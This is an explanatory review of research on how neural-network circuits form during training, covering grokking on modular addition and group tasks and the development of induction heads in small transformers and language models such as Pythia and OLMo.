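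A reduced network generalises faster because of which connections remain, not because it has smaller total weights or fewer connections. Complete networks that started with the same total weights were much slower to generalise. Removing the same number of connections by other standard methods did not help and often made matters worse.

Minegishi and colleagues also began with a network that had only memorised the training pairs. They froze its weights and used gradients to learn which ones to remove. After 2,000 epochs, accuracy on unseen pairs averaged 92 per cent, although no remaining weight had changed. The memorising network evidently contained most of what it needed to generalise, mixed with weights that interfered.

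These results show little about the untrained network, because the choice of which weights to keep comes from a trained network and contains much information about its solution. Even the experiment with frozen weights used training to choose which weights to keep. Selections made early in training failed, which also counts against the idea that the initial weights contain a complete circuit and the other weights only need to be removed.

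The early failures are harder to interpret as evidence about circuit formation. Nanda and colleagues found circuits growing well before the jump in accuracy, whereas the set of largest weights in Minegishi and colleagues' networks changed most rapidly during the jump. The two findings are compatible if memorising weights are still among the largest until cleanup. Selecting weights by size would then mix memorising weights with generalising ones, even if a Fourier transform could separate them.

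### The same phases in other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, repeated the analysis on other groups, mainly the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The networks represented each rearrangement by a matrix instead of an angle, multiplied two matrices, and compared the product with every candidate answer. Mathematicians call a consistent set of such matrices a representation. Each group has several representations, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition.

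Measured by restricted and excluded loss, training again divided into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, although the phases partly overlapped. The restricted loss had only begun to fall by the end of circuit formation, so the circuit could be seen working by itself for less time before the test loss fell than the phase names suggest.

The experiment also shows that a network can learn different circuits at different times. In the main run, the network learned the simplest representation, called the sign, at around epoch 250. The sign records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. This cannot identify the answer, but it rules out half of the 120 candidates, so it reduces the loss even without the other circuits. The network did not learn a second representation, which can identify the answer, until around epoch 50,000. In a separate run, the network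 learned different representations at different times, which produced two distinct episodes of grokking.

Each representation, however, appeared suddenly and at roughly the same time in the two embeddings and the output weights. The circuits therefore formed one after another, since the sign circuit was useful by itself, while the parts of each circuit formed together.

Across 50 random seeds, networks nearly always learned the sign representation early but differed in which other representations they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that favourable initial weights might explain these differences and might even make it possible to predict them before training. A later result by He and colleagues shows how this could work for the frequencies of single neurons, but it doesn't yet predict which circuits a larger network will learn, or when.

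### Do the three phases hold up?

Recent work still describes a competition between memorisation and the circuit, but separates the first two phases less sharply. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) examined networks with one hidden layer when they first reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training pairs. Swaroop identified each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, then replaced the actual weights with clean waves of the same frequency and phases. The original networks had almost no accuracy on unseen pairs at this point, but the cleaned versions already had substantial accuracy. Some of the circuit must therefore have formed during memorisation.

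Even networks that never generalised had learned something useful about the task. Swaroop gave 30 per cent of the training pairs wrong answers and trained the networks until they stopped improving. Their accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.4 per cent, below the 1 per cent expected from guessing. Replacing their weights with clean waves raised it to 95.8 per cent. The same replacement did not produce such an improvement in networks with random weights, so the information behind it must have come from training.

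Recovering an algorithm in this way shows that the input and output weights of many neurons had already matched their frequencies and phases, which is the step that an explanation based on random search would have to account for. It does not show that the network was using the algorithm. Someone who knows what the solution looks like makes the replacement by hand, removing every weaker wave and giving all neurons equal strength, even those that previously contributed little.

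He and colleagues also found that the circuit starts to grow during memorisation, when all the frequencies in a neuron increase at different speeds. They divide the rest of training differently from Nanda and colleagues. In their first stage of generalisation, the gradient strengthens each neuron's leading frequency while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. In the second, which began at around step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent. The total size of the weights was still growing during the first stage, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it was already falling while the circuit formed. Falling total weight is therefore not a necessary sign of circuit formation, although the two studies differed in network, task and share of training pairs.

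A broader proposal is that circuits in general form through seeding, amplification and cleanup. The first two stages resemble the lottery-ticket explanation, with small accidental alignments between weights as the seeds. In the third, regularisation such as weight decay would remove what was left over. Amplification fits the evidence from modular addition well. Cleanup is less general, a limit stated in the proposal. It matters for grokking because memorised answers interfere with the circuit, but networks with enough training data generalise without first removing a memorised solution.

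The doubtful stage of the proposal is seeding, which it compares to crystals forming in a solution. There, random motion must assemble a cluster above a critical size before it can grow, and smaller clusters dissolve. Weight decay could create a similar threshold. In the product of three weights, a small weight w grows at a rate of about w² and decays at λw, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so weights that start below λ shrink. But Nanda and colleagues' runs had no random motion, and all five still formed the circuit. So if modular addition has a threshold, the initial weights and the ordinary gradient are enough to get some frequencies past it.

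## Induction heads in small transformers: taking the forming circuit apart

In modular addition, mismatched parts can rotate smoothly until they agree. It is less obvious that an induction circuit can form this way, because its two heads are in different layers and the later head depends on the earlier one's output. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with only attention heads on sequences of random tokens in which one stretch was repeated later on. In the sequence 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, for example, the stretch 8 3 1 9 occurs twice. The network had to predict the repeated tokens. It saw new sequences at every step, so it could not lower its loss by memorizing them, but the loss still had a plateau followed by a sharp drop.

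In ordinary text, a previous-token head is useful by itself. Here the tokens are independent, so knowing that 8 came before 3 doesn't help the network predict what follows 3 unless it can also find the earlier 8 3 pair. The evolutionary account, in which the previous-token head forms first because it is already useful, therefore cannot explain how this network learned the task.

Copying to the output could still have formed first, because it would help even before any head attended to the right token. Every token the network has to predict is a copy of an earlier one, so a head that slightly raised the probability of all the tokens already in the sequence would usually do better than guessing.

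A previous-token head can also be partly useful before it has formed, because even a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens copies a faint trace of each one. A token's trace is strongest at the position immediately after it, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The token at position 4, for instance, makes up a quarter of the average at position 5, a fifth at position 6 and a tenth at position 11. At the second 8 in the example, a later head that attended to traces of 8 would therefore attend slightly more to the 3 that followed the first 8, which is the right answer.

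In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post that preceded the paper, Nanda acknowledged that he had not checked that the network forms the usual induction circuit on this task. He argued that the network must combine heads somehow, because a single head cannot choose a position by looking at the token next to it. That is enough for the argument against the evolutionary account, but studying how the parts develop requires a network whose circuit is known.

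### A circuit with five steps

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no neurons. Each sequence showed it two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label. They drew the labels at random from a set of five for every sequence, so the network couldn't memorise which label belonged to which character.

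Accuracy soon reached 50 per cent and stayed there, because the network had learned to divide its prediction between the two labels in the sequence. Guessing among all five labels would have given 20 per cent. The loss then dropped suddenly, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The trained network also worked on characters and pairs of labels that it had not seen in training.

By the start of the plateau, the network had therefore learned to use the labels in the sequence but could not yet pick out the right one. This early ability may not have been an early version of the finished circuit. Before the drop, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output, but by the end of training their direct contribution was negligible.

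The finished network contained several induction heads. Removing the strongest one, Head 3, reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the others compensated. Removing any other head had almost no effect. Removing one head at a time would therefore have suggested that most of these heads did nothing, but Head 3 reached 98 per cent accuracy with all the other heads in its layer removed, and several of the others also did well alone. Three heads in the first layer worked as previous-token heads, and some of them passed their output to more than one induction head.

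Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head active at a time. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but some took longer than others. Head 3 was the fastest alone and also formed first in the full network, as the lottery-ticket explanation predicts. The order of the other heads matched less well. The head that formed second in the full network was the third slowest alone.

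Changing the order of the training data made little or no difference. This reshuffling test separates amplification from a random walk, and gradient noise could have affected the timing because each training step used only 32 sequences. This is strong evidence that chance events during training did not determine when the circuit formed, although Singh and colleagues describe the result only in general terms.

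To find out what caused the plateau, they divided the circuit into five steps:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's identity into the current position.
3. A head in the second layer reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the vectors it receives.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label it has found to the output.

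### Holding part of the circuit in its finished state

Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping, which fixes one or more of these steps in their finished state from the start of training while gradient descent trains the rest. To clamp step 1, for instance, they forced a first-layer head to put all its attention on the previous token. To clamp the copying, they set the output scores of the two labels equal to the attention scores that the induction head gave them.

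The researchers clamped what the heads computed instead of fixing their weights because different networks can use different directions for the same computation. When they gave a new network the finished first layer of another, the new network learned much faster if both had started from the same random weights. With different starting weights, even a first layer that works perfectly is less useful because the second layer starts out reading other directions.

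For these experiments, Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer. The results were as follows.

| Steps clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Everything except where the previous-token head attends | Almost unchanged |
| 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
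| 5 and the value part of 3 | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2 and 5, and the value part of 3 | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| 1, 2 and 4, and the query and key parts of 3 | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

Nanda had predicted that a finished previous-token head would make the induction head form easily. This turned out to be only partly right. Supplying the head's attention pattern barely helped. Supplying its complete output made the drop much shorter, but there was still a plateau because matching and copying had to develop together. (This clamp also made the task a little easier, because it delivered the head's output separately instead of adding it to the other information at each position.)

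Singh and colleagues concluded that three interacting parts cause the phase change: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The main clamping results held across five sets of initial weights.

The three parts behave like the weights multiplied together in the product model. Singh and colleagues trained three vectors, a, b and c, to reproduce a target made by multiplying three fixed vectors. When all three could change, the loss plateaued for a long time and then dropped. Fixing c at its final value shortened the plateau, and fixing both b and c removed it.

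### What a smooth curve rules out

When only *a* is left to learn, training resembles the product model with a single weight, whose loss falls exponentially without a plateau. If *a* still contained another weak factor, that factor would make the gradient small at first, and the loss curve would start flat. Singh and colleagues therefore took a smooth exponential curve to mean that the part being learned contained no further interacting parts.

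The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Copying a label involves multiplying at least two weight matrices, the head's value and output matrices, yet its curve has no plateau. Presumably these matrices start large enough, and cover enough directions, to pass on a usable signal before training. A smooth curve therefore rules out a hidden part that starts weak enough to delay the others, but other kinds of multiplication remain possible. Also, none of the clamps left the previous-token head to form alone, so the evidence that it is a single smooth part is less direct than for matching and copying.

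Singh and colleagues also tested how one part's progress affects the next by clamping an induction head's attention at different levels of quality and letting the network learn the copying. With perfect attention, the loss fell exponentially. With 70 per cent of the attention on the right label and 30 per cent on the wrong one, the network still had a useful signal for learning to copy. As the split approached 50–50, the loss fell more slowly, and eventually the usual plateau and drop returned because the network had to learn the task through its other heads.

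When the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss again fell exponentially. The network copied both labels and then subtracted the wrong one. Copying can therefore begin to improve without a finished or even a correct match, as long as the head consistently distinguishes between the two labels.

Clamping also explained why changes to the data delayed the circuit. With more characters, the network learned matching more slowly, and with more labels, it learned copying much more slowly. Neither change slowed the other step. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network's loss, so their causes would have been hard to tell apart without clamping.

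### Nineteen quantities, three of them needed

Muşat and colleagues found the same three parts by analysing a simpler transformer, which has two layers with one attention head each, followed by an output layer. Each attention layer places its output beside its input instead of adding the two, so that they do not interfere. The network receives N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must produce that item's label. The items, labels and position markers are all random vectors.

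With 32-dimensional vectors, this network has 28,672 weights, but Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them in only 19 independent ways. The proof relies on a symmetry in the data. Rotating every item vector in the same way leaves the data as a whole unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. The only matrices that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity matrix, so each block of weights has just one adjustable number, or two for some blocks that handle positions. Weights that start at zero keep this structure throughout training.

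The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that the data are symmetric under rotation. Ordinary training on random samples also produced weights with the predicted structure.

By the end of training, only three of the 19 quantities were large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label of the matching item, and one copies that label to the output. Muşat and colleagues then trained the network with the other 16 fixed at zero. The loss curve was almost the same, and the circuit formed slightly earlier. So in this network, the circuit can form without any temporary structure.

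The three quantities become large in a fixed order:

- **Copying** comes first. Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the sequence, which includes the right label, so outputting a little of that average reduces the loss. The benefit is proportional to 1/N.
- **Matching** comes next. The untrained first layer already leaves a faint trace of each item at the label after it. This trace and the label's share of the output are both proportional to 1/N, so the gradient is proportional to 1/N².
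- **The previous-token part** comes last. Its gradient is proportional to the strength of the matching part, so it grows slowly until matching has developed.

This is the reverse of the order in the evolutionary account, which makes sense because the previous-token head has no separate use in this task. Copying forms early and by itself, but the other two parts grow together, so the previous-token part starts forming before matching is complete. By the paper's equations, when N is large, the strength of the previous-token part is about half the square of the matching strength, so it is already at about 0.125 when matching reaches 0.5.

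### Why longer contexts take longer

Muşat and colleagues count a part as having emerged when its strength passes 0.5. By this definition, the time until all three parts have emerged grows in proportion to N², where N is the number of pairs, so doubling N makes it about four times as long. Their simulations matched this.

The loss falls even later. In the equations, with 100 pairs, copying reaches 0.5 after about 70 units of time, matching after 9,700 and the previous-token part after 17,200. By then the network gives the right label only about 0.5 per cent of its attention, hardly more than it gives each of the other positions. The loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.995, and nearly all of that drop came from copying the average. The large drop comes at about 25,000, when matching and the previous-token part have strengthened each other enough for attention to become selective. The circuit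 has therefore "emerged" about two thirds of the way to the large drop, with almost no effect on performance.

The quadratic result needs stronger assumptions than the reduction to 19 quantities. Only the three quantities may change, and they must start at zero and follow gradient flow. The input vectors must have length one and be perpendicular to one another, which requires at least 2N dimensions. The final item must always come from the last pair, and heads may not attend to their own position. Language models meet none of these conditions exactly. Even so, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that context size, together with batch size, predicts when induction heads form in language models too.

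The theory and the clamping experiments differ on how much learning to copy slows the circuit's formation. In Muşat and colleagues' network, learning to copy takes time proportional to N, so supplying copying in advance would hardly shorten a process that takes time proportional to N². In Singh and colleagues' network, supplying it shortened the process considerably. One likely reason is that their sequences contained only two pairs, so N and N² were not far apart. Their network also had to learn to copy five separate labels, whereas symmetry reduces copying to a single number in the theoretical model.

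In the product model, training never starts if two or more weights are exactly zero, but in this theory the circuit forms even though all three quantities start at zero. It needs no gradient noise or lucky initial weights, because an attention head with zero weights still attends evenly to everything. The transformer's structure thus provides the partial credit that the lottery-ticket explanation attributes to random initial circuits.

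Random initial weights can still matter in a larger network, where they may determine which of several heads forms first. This model has only one head in each layer and keeps its information separate, so training does not have to find heads that work together.

### What checkpoints can miss

Examining each part of the circuit at successive checkpoints, without interfering in training, can give a misleading picture of how that part learns. Singh and colleagues showed this for copying. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they replaced the network's attention with a perfect match and measured the loss to see how good the copying was at that point. The loss curve had a plateau and a sudden drop, as if copying itself consisted of several interacting parts. When they held the same perfect match in place from the start of training, the curve was smoothly exponential.

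The two curves differ because, in the ordinary run, copying received only a weak gradient while matching was poor. Checkpoints show that a part develops late, but not whether it is hard to learn or is held back by something else. Intervening during training can distinguish these cases.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating an induction head in a trained network shows only that the network needs the head at that checkpoint. Testing whether the head's formation caused the ability to develop requires changing that formation during training.

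Some researchers have done this by changing the training data. In *Patterning* (2026), reducing the weight of selected tokens in training almost completely prevented induction heads from forming, and increasing it made them form sooner. Previous-token heads responded similarly, which suggests that their development depended partly on the same examples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that giving more weight to induction examples during certain periods made the heads form as early as step 5,000, whereas their score in the unmodified run peaked at about step 9,000. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order, so the difference came from the intervention. These experiments show that the data affect the timing, but unlike clamping, they do not isolate the part of the circuit that causes the delay.

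Clamping only works if researchers know the circuit well enough to supply a finished version of each step, and Singh and colleagues estimated that each iteration takes about three times as much computation as measuring a checkpoint. It can also change more than the researcher intends. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) raises this concern about a different intervention, which may have altered the gradients and the optimiser's behaviour, so it calls its evidence "interventional" instead of "causal".

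Singh and colleagues found a side effect of this kind. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Someone who had run only the second experiment might have concluded that previous-token heads make induction harder to learn.

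## Induction heads in language models: which part comes first

In natural text, unlike in random tokens, a previous-token head is useful by itself. After "New", the next token could be "York", "ideas" or "evidence", but after "in New", a place name becomes much more likely. Training on natural text could therefore build the circuit one part at a time, as the evolutionary account proposes.

### A narrow window early in training

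Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with about 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of the loss. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference then stayed nearly constant for the rest of training and was about the same in small and large models.

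Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues identified them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Most of the predictions that changed involved repeated text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became better at completing "Dursley". They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

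The two changes could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might learn at this time to pass information between layers in general, which would make many circuits possible at once. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model. In small models without neurons, however, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

They also changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough for the circuit. In the earlier example, an induction head at the second "Ada" has to find "Okafor", but the ordinary key at "Okafor" contains no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues replaced each key with a mixture of two neighbouring keys, which they called a smeared key:

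k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Okafor" now contains part of the key for "Ada", so a single head can find the match. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly develop. Deeper models with smeared keys acquired it earlier than usual.

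Smeared keys replace the previous-token head from the start of training. The rest of the circuit then forms sooner, so building that head and connecting it to the next layer must account for some of the usual delay. Singh and colleagues found the same in a small transformer by clamping the head's output. Neither result shows whether the previous-token head in an ordinary language model is complete before the induction head starts to form, and a window of 2.5 billion tokens is long enough for either order.

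### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at one small network. It had two layers of eight attention heads each, no neurons and about 3 million weights, and was trained on natural text for 50,000 steps.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by tracking the local learning coefficient, λ, without first choosing which abilities to look for. This coefficient describes how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can take any value, and λ is ½. A rising coefficient suggests that the network's solution is becoming more complex. The researchers placed a boundary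 wherever the coefficient levelled off, then examined what had developed between boundaries.

| Training steps | Main developments |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The network learns to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It begins to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token |
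| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No further significant change found |

The previous-token heads thus came first, as the evolutionary account predicts. They may have done so because they already helped predict common three-token sequences in the second stage. Predicting the last token of such a sequence requires information from before the current token, and some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token during this stage. Even a head that attended to several recent tokens would help, so training could have sharpened its attention before any induction head existed. Ablating the previous-token heads at around step 8,000, just before the induction scores rise, would directly measure how much they helped prediction on their own.

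However, the previous-token heads were still improving while the induction heads formed in the fourth stage.

Five runs with different initial weights and data orders went through the same first four stages, as measured by the coefficient. The exact boundaries between stages depend on how much one smooths the curve, and Hoogland and colleagues did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the circuit. The coefficient fell during the third stage, so by this measure the network became simpler while its previous-token heads were forming. This fits poorly with saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which each stage adds structure. Hoogland and colleagues suggested that the interaction between heads might be responsible, but did not establish a cause.

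### The link between the heads

Two heads in different layers can work together only if the later one reads the directions that the earlier one writes. Researchers measure this with a composition score, calculated from the weights:

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK is the matrix the later head uses to match queries to keys, W_OV is the matrix the earlier head uses to copy information, and ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix. The score is high if the two matrices use the same directions. This network's internal vectors have 256 dimensions, so two unrelated random matrices would score about 1/√256, or 0.06.

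*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with other signs of the circuit in the same network. The link between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, and faster from about step 8,500. The induction heads' attention scores rose mostly after step 8,500. Wang and colleagues also estimated how small changes to each head's weights affect the loss on repeated sequences, compared with the loss on text in general. This measure also began to change slowly around step 2,000, then changed rapidly shortly before step 10,000.

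The two layers were therefore adapting to each other thousands of steps before the circuit had much visible effect. In later stages, the future induction heads' links to other first-layer heads weakened. The product model leaves out the problem of how a head becomes linked to the right partner among many. Here the pairings seem to have formed gradually, as some links strengthened and others weakened.

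### Does the order only reflect dependence?

The order of the stages may reveal less about training than it seems to. An induction score measures how strongly a head attends from the second "Ada" to "Okafor". Even a second-layer head with perfect weights would score close to zero until a first-layer head supplied the marks it uses. The previous-token score does not depend on the second layer in this way, so in the usual circuit it must rise first, whether training builds the heads one after another or strengthens both together.

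In the transformer that Muşat and colleagues analysed, matching developed before the previous-token part, but attention scores alone would have made matching look late.

The composition score partly avoids this objection, because it depends only on the weights. Its early rise counts against a strictly serial account, in which the induction head starts to develop only when the previous-token head is ready. But the score cannot show which head changed to fit the other. It also divides out the size of the matrices, so it measures how well the heads fit together, not how strongly they act.

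A mixed account fits these results best, in which the circuit would start to form as the evolutionary account describes and then finish rapidly through mutual amplification in the same run. In natural text, attending to recent tokens reduces the loss early, which gives the previous-token head a start that it lacks on random tokens. The connection to the second layer begins to grow while that head is still crude, and the two then improve together.

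### A steady supply of data behind a sudden rise

A sudden rise could also come from the training data, if the network happens to receive a batch of unusually helpful examples and the circuit forms in response. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested which examples matter in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. The Pythia family has publicly available checkpoints and a known data order.

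They used influence functions, which estimate how a training example changes some property of a network without retraining it. If f measures how well a head performs induction, the estimated influence of example z is

−∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H describes the curvature of the loss. The expression −H⁻¹∇L(z) approximates how the weights would shift if z counted slightly more, and multiplying by ∇f gives the resulting change in the head. Chen, Luo and Pan included only the head's own weights in this calculation.

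The most influential tenth of the examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters. To check the estimates, the researchers retrained the models with at most 10 per cent of the examples removed or duplicated. Removing influential examples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random examples made almost no difference. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way, so the influential examples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

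The influential examples were spread evenly over training, although the induction scores rose suddenly. To test whether their timing mattered, Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential examples from earlier or later steps. These substitutes worked better than random ones, whichever steps they came from. Induction scores still rose when they blocked the gradients from 95 per cent of the examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500. Chen, Luo and Pan concluded that induction heads form through steady accumulation.

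This rules out a special batch as the cause of the sudden rise. But the accumulation was measured in the training data, not in the heads. Pythia's training data are shuffled, so useful examples would be evenly spread whatever happened inside the network. It is more informative that adding or removing useful examples changes how quickly the heads form. This suggests a consistent push from the gradient, since repetitive text would have no obvious reason to matter more than other text if the search were driven only by undirected noise.

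*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* found that, in a small language model, giving extra weight to induction examples sped up the development of induction heads much more after the circuit had started to form than before. Amplification predicts this, because each useful example helps more once the circuit's other parts are partly in place.

The same work found a possible early sign of the circuit in Pythia. From about step 128, or 0.27 billion tokens, changes that helped with one repeated sequence increasingly helped with others. Olsson and colleagues' window starts after about ten times as many tokens. But a general tendency to repeat tokens from earlier in the text might produce the same sign, so this is weaker evidence of an early circuit than the composition scores.

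### Teaching the prerequisites first

If some parts of the circuit must form before others can, the order of the training examples should matter. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Should Data Teach?*, using influence scores like those of Chen, Luo and Pan. They divided the circuit into binding (the previous-token part), matching, and transport (copying the answer to the output).

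Their schedule started with examples that use the parts together, then moved on to examples chosen for matching alone. They compared this order with the reverse order and with a random mixture of the same examples, using a model with 160 million weights. Teaching the parts together first worked best. After 2.5 billion tokens, the model trained this way predicted text better overall than the one trained on the mixture, particularly mathematics and code, but not web text.

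Binding became usable early with or without a special schedule, whereas a schedule sped up matching. This supports the view that the previous-token part comes first in natural text and suggests that matching is what delays the circuit. Starting with examples for the previous-token head alone might make sense if the parts form strictly in sequence, but starting with joint examples makes more sense if they strengthen one another.

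Examples that scored as influential while the circuit was forming were more effective for training the model than those that did so at the end of training. The examples that most affect a working circuit apparently differ from those that best help build one.

In a larger test, Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 1.485 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They moved 1.2 billion selected tokens to the start of training and left the total data unchanged. This model matched the final result of an ordinary run after 82 billion tokens and stayed ahead to the end. The test does not isolate the effect of teaching prerequisites first, because the ordinary run did not begin with the same selected examples in another order. A lower loss on general text also does not show that the induction circuit was responsible, since the selected examples may have taught the model other things.

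### Heads that leave the circuit

Studies of small networks often stop soon after the circuit forms, but training a large language model continues for hundreds of times longer, and the circuit keeps changing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads in three models at up to ten checkpoints each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion weights each. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights but uses only about a billion of them for each token.

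Xu tested every head on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which one token occurred twice. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the token after the first occurrence was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions. The overlap in the table is the number of heads in both the first and the final circuit, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Model | Length of training (tokens) | Induction first appears | All heads of the final circuit have appeared | Overlap of first and final circuits |
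|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | about 6 billion | 80 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | about 10 billion | 3,048 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | by 20 billion, the first checkpoint | 1,677 billion | 0.29 |

In OLMo, the overlap was low because heads joined late, and none dropped out. In the other two models, strong heads also dropped out. OLMoE's two best induction heads at the first checkpoint fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training, while another head rose from 25 to 165.

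These checkpoints are too far apart to show which part came first. Pythia's jump from about 1 billion tokens to about 6 billion, skipping the whole window that Olsson and colleagues identified. But they do show that one head was changing before it performed induction. Between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, the effective number of independent directions in the output of Pythia's best induction head rose from 2.6 to 27. Its induction score was still below 1 at that point and did not pass the threshold until about 6 billion tokens. Xu cautions that the number of directions indicates specialisation in general, so the early change may not have been specific to induction.

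To test whether heads still contribute to the circuit after losing the induction pattern, Xu removed the declining heads and measured accuracy on the random sequences. In Pythia, removing them when the circuit first appeared lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no meaningful difference. By then, these heads had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains.

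In OLMoE, the effect of removing a declining head depended on what the head had become. One had also become an attention sink, and removing it had almost no effect. The head whose score had fallen from 156 to 1 now attended to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. This is a large drop given that the models were right only about 4 to 5 per cent of the time on these sequences at the end of training. Removing random heads from the same layers had much smaller effects.

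Xu concluded that this head had moved to a different role within the circuit. The usual induction circuit doesn't need a head that finds earlier copies of the current token and passes that information on, but Olsson and colleagues described a variant in GPT-2 that uses one. The earlier head passes on the position of the previous copy, and the induction head attends to the position after it. The ablations don't show whether OLMoE does something similar. If it does, asking when the previous-token head formed would miss part of its circuit. The evidence also comes from one training run per model, and only OLMoE had a head that changed roles in this way.

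### The same algorithm with different heads

Turnover also occurs in circuits for tasks other than induction. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of a model's performance when they corrupted all the others.

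One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit detects that "John" has occurred twice and suppresses attention to it, which lets heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Induction heads help detect the repetition. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In another task, a head that predicted the next item in a series lost this behaviour late in training, at the same time as a different head acquired more of it.

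Performance barely dropped, and the algorithm stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues measured what share of each step in the name circuit depended on the expected type of head, identifying the relevant heads anew at each checkpoint. These shares were mostly above 50 per cent and remained stable after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The models differed slightly. For example, the smallest, unlike the larger ones, did not use heads that detect duplicate tokens. These tasks are simple enough for even small models to learn, and harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

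The timing was similar across sizes as well. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner, and on the name task the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, were slower than some medium-sized ones. This is some evidence against the idea that circuits form when chance brings the right heads together, since a working combination might then arise sooner in a model with many more heads. The evidence is only suggestive, because size changes much else about training.

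### When has a circuit formed?

Because heads can be replaced during training, "the circuit formed" can refer to when any set of heads first performs the computation or to when all the heads in the final circuit are in place. In OLMo, the first happened after about 10 billion tokens, when induction appeared. The second happened only at the final checkpoint, after about 300 times as many tokens, when the last head of the final circuit passed Xu's threshold.

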